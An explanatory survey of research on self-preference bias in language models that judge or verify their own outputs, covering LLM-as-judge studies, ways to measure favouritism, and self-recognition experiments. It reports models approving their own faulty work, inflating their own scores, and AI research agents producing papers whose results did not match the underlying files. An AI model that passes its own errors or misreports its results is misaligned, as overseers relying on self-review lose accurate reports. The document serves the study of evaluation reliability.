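# Self-preference and shared blind spots when language models critique their own outputs

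## How a model comes to judge its own work, and two ways this fails

Many systems built on large language models have the same model check the text it generated. For example, a coding assistant reviews its own patch before submitting it, or a chatbot drafts an answer, comments on the draft and rewrites it. This costs little and needs no human reader, but it fails in two ways. A model may rate its own output more highly than the quality warrants, which researchers call self-preference bias. It may also overlook an error in its own output that it catches in other text.

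### Turns, context and a second look

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. It draws on two stores of information. *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the knowledge that training leaves in a model's weights from the context, which is the text in front of the model. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can refer to while it generates, including the response it is writing.

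In a chat system, markers divide the context into user turns, which normally hold what a person or surrounding software sent, and assistant turns, which normally hold what the model wrote. The markers are only text, so a developer can put a sentence the model never produced into an assistant turn, or put the model's own answer into a user turn as if someone else had sent it. The model keeps no separate record of what it wrote, so it can identify its own work only from where a passage appears in the conversation, how it is worded, and any label that names the author.

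The same model can serve as generator, which produces an output, and as critic, which checks, scores or comments on it. Only the instructions change. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had each model write news summaries, rate summaries and guess which ones were its own. "Self" in this literature means only that the generator and critic share the same weights, and does not imply that the model has any notion of itself.

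Suppose a coding agent, a system in which a model edits files and runs commands, has to write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It produces this:

```
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(n):
        result += i
    return result
```

In Python, `range(n)` stops at *n* − 1, so `total(4)` returns 6 when the right answer is 10. The agent now reviews its function. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, distinguish three settings for this review. The model can judge the code in the same turn in which it wrote it. It can answer a follow-up question, with the code in its previous turn. Or it can review the code in a fresh context, a new conversation where the function appears in a user turn without the exchange that produced it.

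A review is on-policy when the model judges text it has just generated, and off-policy when it judges fixed text from another source. Developers usually test a reviewer off-policy, on a stored collection of patches, and then deploy it on-policy. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient on-policy, so a stored test set can make a reviewer look more reliable than it will be in use.

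### Self-feedback and "self-enhancement" in 2023

In March 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for self-critique, a loop of three prompts. The first prompt is for an initial output, the second for specific and actionable feedback on it, and the third for a rewrite based on that feedback. Each new prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop stops when the feedback indicates that nothing remains to fix or after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments). In one example, similar to the function above, the model writes code that sums the numbers from 1 to *N* with a loop, its feedback is that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 would be faster, and the rewrite uses the formula. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but there was almost no gain in mathematics because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything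 looks good" in 94% of cases.

Three months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* presented the first systematic study of models as judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace expensive human raters of chatbots with a strong model such as GPT-4, and they described ways to do so. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots compared, while single scores drift more and can miss small differences between two good answers.

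Zheng and colleagues also asked whether judges favoured their own answers. They called this "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, though later work mostly calls it self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some of their competitors. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it would have to rephrase one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

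### Choosing, scoring and fixing

The reviewing agent could face any of three tasks, and self-critique can fail differently in each. It may have to choose between its own `total` and another model's version. It may have to score `total` alone, say from 0 to 10. Or it may have to find the fault and repair it by changing `range(n)` to `range(n + 1)`. A score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show where the fault is, and the agent can choose between two functions without looking for faults.

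Often the score is just a yes or no, and the critic is then called a verifier. A verifier can err by passing a wrong output (false acceptance) or failing a correct one (false rejection). *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images and then check the answers, reports false acceptances as a share of the wrong answers and false rejections as a share of the correct ones. Separating the two rates matters because overall accuracy can hide a useless verifier. If 80 of 100 functions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, yet its false acceptance rate is 100%. The paper therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which would be 50% for this verifier.

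Overrating work and missing an error are separate faults, because a critic can find an error and still give too high a score. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had models grade real high-school mathematics papers and compared the marks with those of expert graders. In one trigonometry problem, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so everything after that line concerned the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro quoted the faulty step and labelled it a "Major Error", but still awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert had given 2. The model had granted credit for later steps that followed properly from the mistake, which the marking scheme did not allow. This was not self-preference, since the work was a student's, but an agent could likewise note that its own loop stops one short and still give `total` a 9.

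A model can also miss many faults without favouring its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to very hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly everything "Correct", whichever model had written it. All three verifiers in that comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4, spotted Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the stronger models. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4 graded pairs of answers from two much weaker models to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one of these cases, it could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was grading.

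A critic's high rate of accepting its own errors is evidence of self-preference only if the critic is stricter with comparable errors from other models.

### Five suspected causes and what each predicts

One suggestion is that the agent goes easy on `total` because it recognises the code as its own. Panickssery and colleagues argued for this explanation after finding that self-preference rises with a model's ability to identify its own text, but they added that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

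A preference for familiar style could explain self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) looked at perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for it. They found that most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than human raters did, whoever had written it. On this account, a judge favours its own output because it favours any text that resembles what it would have written. In one example, the models were asked to list blue items. GPT-4 opened its answer by explaining that it cannot see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. Neither answer contained an error. The human rater and GPT-3.5 both preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose the answer with the disclaimer.

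A different kind of explanation is that a model's response to an error depends on where the error appears in the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 into a user turn, and the model corrected it. When the same statement was in the assistant turn, the model stopped without correcting it. Ignorance cannot explain this failure, because the model had corrected the same error in the user turn.

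The remaining two causes arise because the generator and critic are the same model. They may share a gap in knowledge. If training left the model with a false belief about how `range` behaves, it will write the wrong loop and then approve it. They may also share a way of reasoning. The model might state the rule for `range` correctly when asked, yet make the same mistake each time it traces the loop. Jin and colleagues had models answer the medical questions again without showing them the earlier wrong answer, and most of the time they made the same mistake or a compatible one. Deference to the earlier answer therefore can't fully explain the errors, but the result doesn't show whether knowledge, reasoning or the reading of the image was at fault.

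These causes can operate together, but when an experimenter changes one thing, the effect on the failure should depend on which cause is present. Each row of the table gives the expected effect if that cause acted alone.

| Suspected cause | Hide the author's name | Reword the text | Clear the context | Replace the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of own text | Little change, if the wording still gives the author away | Falls | Little change | Disappears |
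| Familiar style | No change | Falls, if the rewrite evens out familiarity | Little change | Falls only if the new critic finds other text familiar |
| Position in the conversation | No change | No change | Disappears | Disappears if the new critic reads the text in a user turn |
| Shared gap in knowledge | No change | No change | No change | Falls where the new critic has the missing fact |
| Shared reasoning | No change | Little change | Little change | Falls where the new critic reasons differently |

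Hiding the author's name is the easiest safeguard to apply but the least informative test, since none of the five causes depends on the judge seeing a name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own output without knowing who had written it, and telling them weakened the preference by about 8%. Khullar and colleagues, working with code and computer actions, also found that a plain statement of authorship did very little. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used items with almost no stylistic trace of the model that wrote them, and found self-preference only when the items were labelled as the judge's own or another's. The effect of a label seems to depend on what other information the judge has.

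Rewording can't show whether a model favors its own answers because it recognizes them or because their style is familiar, since a rewrite that hides the author usually also changes how familiar the text is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model rewrite both answers in each pair into one common style. The excess win rate that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers, relative to a panel of stronger models, dropped from 18.7% to 7.2%. Surface wording therefore accounted for more than half of the bias in that case, but not all of it.

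Clearing the context is a cleaner test because, of the possible causes, it should remove only position. If a model is still more lenient toward its own work in a fresh context, that leniency needs another explanation. Jin and colleagues tested six models in fresh contexts with the author hidden, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

Replacing the critic changes nearly everything at once, so it may fix a bias without showing what caused it. It can also fail if the replacement has the same preferences. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five preferred GPT-4's descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Any extra preference for a model's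 own descriptions was too small to detect, so swapping one of these judges for another would have kept most of the bias. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the task was a matter of taste, with no errors to find.

None of the four changes distinguishes a gap in knowledge from a fault in reasoning. To do that, the experimenter has to give the critic the missing information and see whether it helps. Zheng and colleagues came close in a small mathematics test. GPT-4's wrong approvals fell from 14 in 20 to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. But an instruction to reason step by step, with no new information, alone cut them to 6, so GPT-4 already had much of what it needed to catch those errors.

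## Measuring self-preference without mistaking better work for bias

Suppose a coding agent and a rival model each write the same 100 functions, and in every pair exactly one version passes the tests. If the agent's version passes in 70 pairs, a perfect judge would vote for the agent 70 times, so the agent could vote for itself 70% of the time without bias. If it voted for itself only half the time, it would reject at least 20 of its own correct functions.

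A model's high rate of votes for its own outputs is evidence of bias only if it exceeds the rate those outputs deserve. The deserved rate is hard to establish for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used to measure self-preference, because a summary has no single correct answer to check against. Later researchers have tried several ways to make a fair comparison, and the amount of bias they find depends heavily on which one they choose.

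### Splitting the bias into two kinds of error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the arithmetic. For each question, the judge compares its own answer with one from a reference model, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own. The average of these probabilities is the self-preference score. Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one, according to an answer key or an independent panel. Bias is the difference:

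bias = self-preference score − accuracy

It helps to split the questions into those where the judge's answer is better and those where it is worse. Let *A* be the accuracy, *R* the average probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer is better, and *H* the same probability when its answer is worse. *H* is the harmful self-preference. The first group makes up a share *A* of the questions and the second a share 1 − *A*, so

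self-preference score = *A* × *R* + (1 − *A*) × *H*

Subtracting *A* from both sides and collecting terms gives

bias = (1 − *A*) × *H* − *A* × (1 − *R*)

The first term is how often the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is how often it wrongly rejects it. Suppose the judge's own answers are right 70% of the time, its harmful rate is 0.60, and it picks its own answer at a rate of 0.90 when that answer is right. The first term is then 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, the second is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the bias is the difference, 0.11. In the coding example, the agent would vote for its own broken function in 18 pairs out of 100 and reject its own working function in 7.

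Because the two terms offset each other, a judge with zero bias can still be a poor one. If the rate when right fell from 0.90 to about 0.74, the second term would also be 0.18 and the bias would be zero, but the agent would decide 36 pairs wrongly instead of 25. Researchers who care about the damage therefore tend to look at the harmful rate alone.

The harmful rate can also be high without any self-preference. A judge that picks at random will choose its own answer half the time when that answer is worse. If its accuracy on the problems is only 0.30, guessing alone gives it a measured bias of 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.20, nearly twice the bias in the worked example.

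### How much self-preference is deserved

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *Beyond the Surface*) counted the deserved votes by using tasks with checkable answers. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and short Python programming tasks from MBPP+, which comes with tests. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The judges did not see which model had written each answer. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a judge picked a different winner each time, the researchers recorded a tie.

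Stronger models voted for themselves more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 between a model's accuracy and its rate of self-votes on the three tasks. But stronger models were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging. Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself in 55% of the mathematics comparisons. Among the pairs where exactly one answer was correct, 97% of its self-votes went to the correct answer, compared with 52% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. On MMLU, 84% of Qwen's self-votes and 33% of Llama's were correct. Most of a strong model's self-preference was therefore justified, at least on these tasks.

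Chen and colleagues found, however, that when the strong model Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, it voted for its own answer over a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics, 73% on MMLU and 63% in programming. Llama-3.2-3B did so 33%, 30% and 44% of the time. A model can deserve most of its self-votes and still have a high harmful rate, because the two measures cover different groups of pairs. For example, suppose a judge compares 100 pairs with one correct answer each, and its own answer is correct in 95 and wrong in 5. If it votes for itself in 93 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 96% of its self-votes are deserved and its harmful rate is 80%.

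Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with capability, but the trend is uneven. It was weak in programming, and Llama-3.3-70B had a harmful rate of only 34% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% is also based on few cases, because it seldom fails a problem that a much weaker model solves. Its rate was 100% against five of the seven opponents but close to 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The average weights all seven rates equally, however few problems each is based on.

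Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the problems. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, and a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution. It might then accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for exactly this possibility. It works one question at a time:

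1. Find a question where the judge's answer is worse than the reference model's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
2. Find a third model whose answer to the same question also loses to that reference answer.
3. Put the third model's answer in place of the judge's, and have the judge vote again against the same reference answer.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

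In step 3, neither answer is the judge's own, so a vote for the worse answer must have a cause other than self-preference. The difference in step 4 is the extra support the judge gives to its own bad answer. The researchers average over both orders of presentation and all qualifying third models. They then average the differences across questions and test whether the result is significantly above zero.

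Suppose the agent votes for its own faulty `total` function over a correct one 60% of the time, and for another model's faulty function in its place 54% of the time. The harmful rate is 60%, but only 6 percentage points of it depend on which model wrote the function.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by both Chen groups. They tested 16 models on 9 datasets, with 37,448 pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model, so about 10% was specific to a model's own answers. In 44% of the experiments, models favored their own wrong answers no more than another model's, or less. Half of the results lost statistical significance.

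The results vary widely around the average, and the table shows some of them. Its starting figures differ from those of Chen and colleagues because its rates are average vote probabilities, whereas they counted final verdicts.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Worse answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | −18 points | 59 |
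| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47% | −23 points | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 34% | −8 points | 2,341 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 44% | 23 points | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21% | −4 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62% | 19 points | 50 |

With the control applied, GPT-4 no longer shows self-preference on news summaries, the task on which Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to self-recognition. But on MMLU, the largest Qwen and Llama models still show an excess of 19 to 23 points, while most small models show little. Larger models therefore still tend to favour themselves more, though this tendency is much weaker than it was without the control.

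The negative figures for GPT-4's summaries give no sign that it favours itself, and they are only weak evidence that it favours other models. The stand-ins for its summaries came from three later models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. The control guarantees only that the stand-in's summary loses to the reference summary. The stand-in's summary may still be better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 would be right to give it more support. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked for it by comparing how often judges and their stand-ins beat the reference models overall. They found a correlation of 0.85, which makes a large general mismatch unlikely but doesn't rule out one on a particular dataset.

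Another result supports the idea that judges are often guessing. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly each judge split its vote between the two answers. Judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers were about equally undecided about other models' wrong answers, again with a correlation of 0.85.

### What the swap removes besides guessing

The subtraction cancels everything that affects the judge's own answer and the stand-in's answer equally, including some effects that matter. An agent that is wrong about how `range` works will approve another model's faulty loop as readily as its own, so the excess is zero even though the agent still can't catch its bug. The measurement would miss any blind spot that the judge shares with the stand-in. It would also miss a preference for a familiar style if the stand-in writes like the judge. Roytburg and colleagues tested part of this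 by excluding stand-ins from the judge's own model family, and the results changed very little.

The control can also overstate self-preference. The stand-in may have made a different mistake, perhaps one the judge easily spots, whereas the judge found its own mistake plausible enough to write. The excess would then reflect which mistake the judge finds more convincing, regardless of who wrote it.

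To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, the excess was 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B (up from 4 with all stand-ins), 12 for Qwen2.5-32B (unchanged) and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B (down from 13). It was zero or negative for the other eight judges. The shared wrong answer can't explain the excess in the three large models, because the stand-ins gave the same answer. These models may have recognised their own text or found its reasoning more familiar, and the swap can't distinguish between these explanations.

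Jin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for verifiers and expressed it as odds ratios.

The control also changes how effective step-by-step reasoning appears to be as a remedy. When Chen and colleagues let judges reason before voting, harmful self-preference fell sharply, from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues measured the excess instead and found mixed results. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess in mathematics rose from −3 to 18. Reasoning can help a judge find the right answer more often and still leave it more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

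### Telling a harsh reviewer from a partial one

Many systems ask reviewers to score each answer instead of choosing between two, and some reviewers give higher scores than others. If GPT-4o gives its own answers 0.95 where people give them 0.90, it may favour its own answers, or it may score all answers higher than people do.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, their model is

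judge's score = judge's general severity + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own work + bonus for its model family + noise

The human score stands for the answer's real quality, and sensitivity is how closely the judge's score follows it. Self-preference is the bonus for own work, the extra score a judge gives its own answer over an equally good one by an unrelated model. Their illustration sets severity aside and uses a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25. If two answers both have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

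The same numbers show how favouritism can go unnoticed. If the judge's own answer has a quality of 0.3 and the rival's has 0.6, the scores come out at 0.49 and 0.48, which looks like a fair judgement of two equally good answers. Without the human scores, we couldn't tell that the judge's answer was half as good as the rival's.

To estimate these quantities, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then rated the answers too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models barely did so, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families.

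The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could determine which one ranked higher.

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human scores. The three raters all agreed on 81% of the ratings, but nearly all the scores were high, and after a correction for chance their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. The findings still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of models from other families. A harder problem is that the regression assumes people and judges like the same things, apart from the judge's preference for itself. If GPT-4 likes disclaimers and also writes them, as in the example from Wataoka and colleagues, the regression will count that taste as self-preference.

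### Comparing answers of equal quality

Human ratings are expensive, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday prompts and had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10. They counted two answers to the same prompt as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points, in which case an unbiased judge should have no reason to choose its own.

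Each judge saw each equal pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which neither answer was the judge's. In each of these pairs, they named one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74% of equal pairs, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19% of them, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Self-preference had no clear link to the quality of a model's answers.

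The baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. It counts every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge that always picks the longer answer would choose the target exactly half the time, giving a baseline of 0.5. If that judge also always wrote the longest answer, it would choose its own answer in every pair, a rate of 1.0, and get a self-preference score of 50 points purely for liking length. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it likes some feature of other models' answers that its own lack. The baseline does correct for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers, which matters because some models almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

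The results also depend on how two models rated which answers were equal in quality. Human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, deliberately including close calls, into groups of similar quality and agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs. Seven of the 20 judges failed a basic test that required picking the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Four of those seven did little better than chance, so their bias scores are not very informative.

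Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy on four of the models that favoured themselves most. The judge picked a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those picks decided the overall winner. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

### Checklists with a right answer

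Another approach, rubric-based evaluation, leaves the judge less room for opinion by giving it a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas". In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this prevents favouritism. They chose criteria that a program can check, so they knew every correct verdict.

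One way to measure self-preference is to take the criteria that a judge's own output fails, find the share that the judge wrongly marks as met, and divide it by the same share for outputs from unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient with all outputs gets a ratio of 1. A ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own output as in an unrelated model's.

On instructions like the one about commas, the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. Some ratios were higher in programming, where the judges had to say whether code would pass particular tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. GPT-5's ratio was 20, that of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8.

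GPT-5 was the most accurate judge despite its ratio of 20, giving the correct verdict 97% of the time. A ratio can become very large when errors are this rare. A judge that passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

Pombal and colleagues also considered the objection that GPT-5 fails only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. They grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly and recalculated the ratio in each group. For GPT-5 it was about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, so difficulty explains part of its ratio but leaves a large bias. For gpt-oss-120b the ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, too close to 1 to show favouritism there. This control is coarser than Roytburg and colleagues' because outputs of similar difficulty can still contain different mistakes. The results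 still suggest that favouritism in recent models can be considerable even after allowing for difficulty.

Self-preference also depends on the format of the judgment. On the same instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they worked through a checklist. Giving a single overall score limited the bias about as well as a checklist did. They suggest that a judge may find it easier to identify its own answer when it sees another model's answer beside it. Higher reasoning effort did not reduce the bias.

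Many criteria have no program to check them. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, includes criteria about tone and about when to send someone to emergency care. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference on HealthBench and subtracted each judge's average leniency. GPT-5 still inflated its own score by 4 to 5 points out of 100, and the small Gemma-3-4B inflated its own by 11. Llama 4 Maverick did not inflate its own score. Communication and emergency referral were among the topics where judges favoured themselves most.

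A bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the same model's behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both of these studies, marked itself down on the everyday prompts used by Yang and colleagues and was roughly neutral on HealthBench and the simple instructions. In programming, however, it overlooked its own failures nearly twice as often as those of other models.

### When severity matters more than favouritism

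In some settings, favouritism is a minor problem compared with differences in how harshly models grade. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, each produce 39 computer science papers, doing all the research from the first idea onward. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers on a scale from 0 to 10, with access to the code and results behind them. The table gives the average scores.

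| Author of the papers | Score from Codex | Score from Claude Code | Score from Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Code | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Kimi Code | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| All three | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

On average, Kimi Code scored the same papers 2.8 points higher than Codex did. It gave its lowest scores to its own papers, but those scores were still higher than the ones either of the other reviewers gave them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the differences came mostly from how harshly each reviewer scored in general, and much less from self-preference.

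The table does contain a trace of favouritism. Each reviewer scored its own papers higher than expected from the average score it gives and the average score its papers receive, by about 0.3 for Claude Code, 0.6 for Codex and 0.2 for Kimi Code. Codex stands out because it scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's higher. Its preference may be justified, because Zhang and colleagues found results that did not match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, compared with 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A reviewer that gives such mismatches a lot of weight would prefer Codex's papers whoever had written them.

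When an agent reviews its own work, how harshly it grades can matter more than the small bonus it gives itself. Suppose each agent submits a paper once it scores that paper 5 or higher. Kimi Code would submit its average paper and Codex would revise its average paper, although all three reviewers rated Codex's papers higher.

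## Whether models recognise their own text, and whether that makes them prefer it

A model judging answers may favour its own because it recognises them. This can explain self-preference only if an ordinary model can identify its own text without a label and doing so changes its verdict. Panickssery and colleagues offered evidence for both in April 2024, and most later research on the question starts from their experiment.

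### The summary experiment

Researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote their own summaries of the articles. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. The model had to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its own summary. They averaged this probability over both orders of the summaries, because the order alone often decided the answer. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the summaries changed places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

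Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to chance. All three did best when the other summary was written by a human, so part of this skill is spotting machine-written text in general.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples from 500 articles that were labelled only with who had written which summary. Both models passed 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, although the training never marked those summaries as better. The table gives GPT-3.5's average probabilities for its own summary on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 means no preference.

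| Training given to GPT-3.5 | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Authorship, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Authorship, XSUM articles | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Which summary is longer, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Which summary has more vowels, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Recognition and preference scores fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other. The length and vowel rows are controls, which Panickssery and colleagues used to test whether any fine-tuning would disturb this relation. The control models lay on the same line. The researchers also considered whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would justify a stronger preference. It had not, since judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before training.

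### What fine-tuning can show

The control rows also suggest a simpler explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary gave low probabilities to its own summaries on both the authorship and preference questions, as it would if it were still picking the longer one. The prompts for length, authorship and preference are worded almost identically, and all require a single digit as the answer, so a model trained on one question may keep answering it when the wording changes. If so, recognition and preference would agree after any training, and the linear relationship between them would be weak evidence about why an untrained judge prefers its own text.

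Later training experiments partly address this worry. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained three open-weight models to identify their own text and tested them on question formats left out of the training. The models' rate of preferring their own text rose by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared two texts and 7 points when they judged one. The training could also raise how highly a model ranked its own answers in AlpacaEval, a standard test in which the judge ranks many models' answers to everyday instructions. That task is much less like the training questions, so an answering habit left over from training is less likely to explain the increase.

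Fine-tuning therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise its own text and that learning this can create or strengthen self-preference. It can't show that a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has the skill or uses it when judging. The best evidence for that in the original experiment is a correlation measured before any training. Across pairs of XSUM summaries, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer a summary when it was more confident of having written it (a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Panickssery and colleagues described their results as evidence for the causal claim, not proof of it. GPT-4's self-preference on these summaries also disappeared in the re-analysis by Roytburg and colleagues.

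### Ten models that could not name themselves

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave a harder test to models that had not been trained for the task. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote stories, explanations and opinion essays from 20 prompts, producing 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model then read every text and chose its author from a list of all ten models.

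The models identified the correct author 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their answers on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good prose with GPT and Claude, and in one case GPT-5 ruled itself out on the mistaken premise that GPT-5 had not been released.

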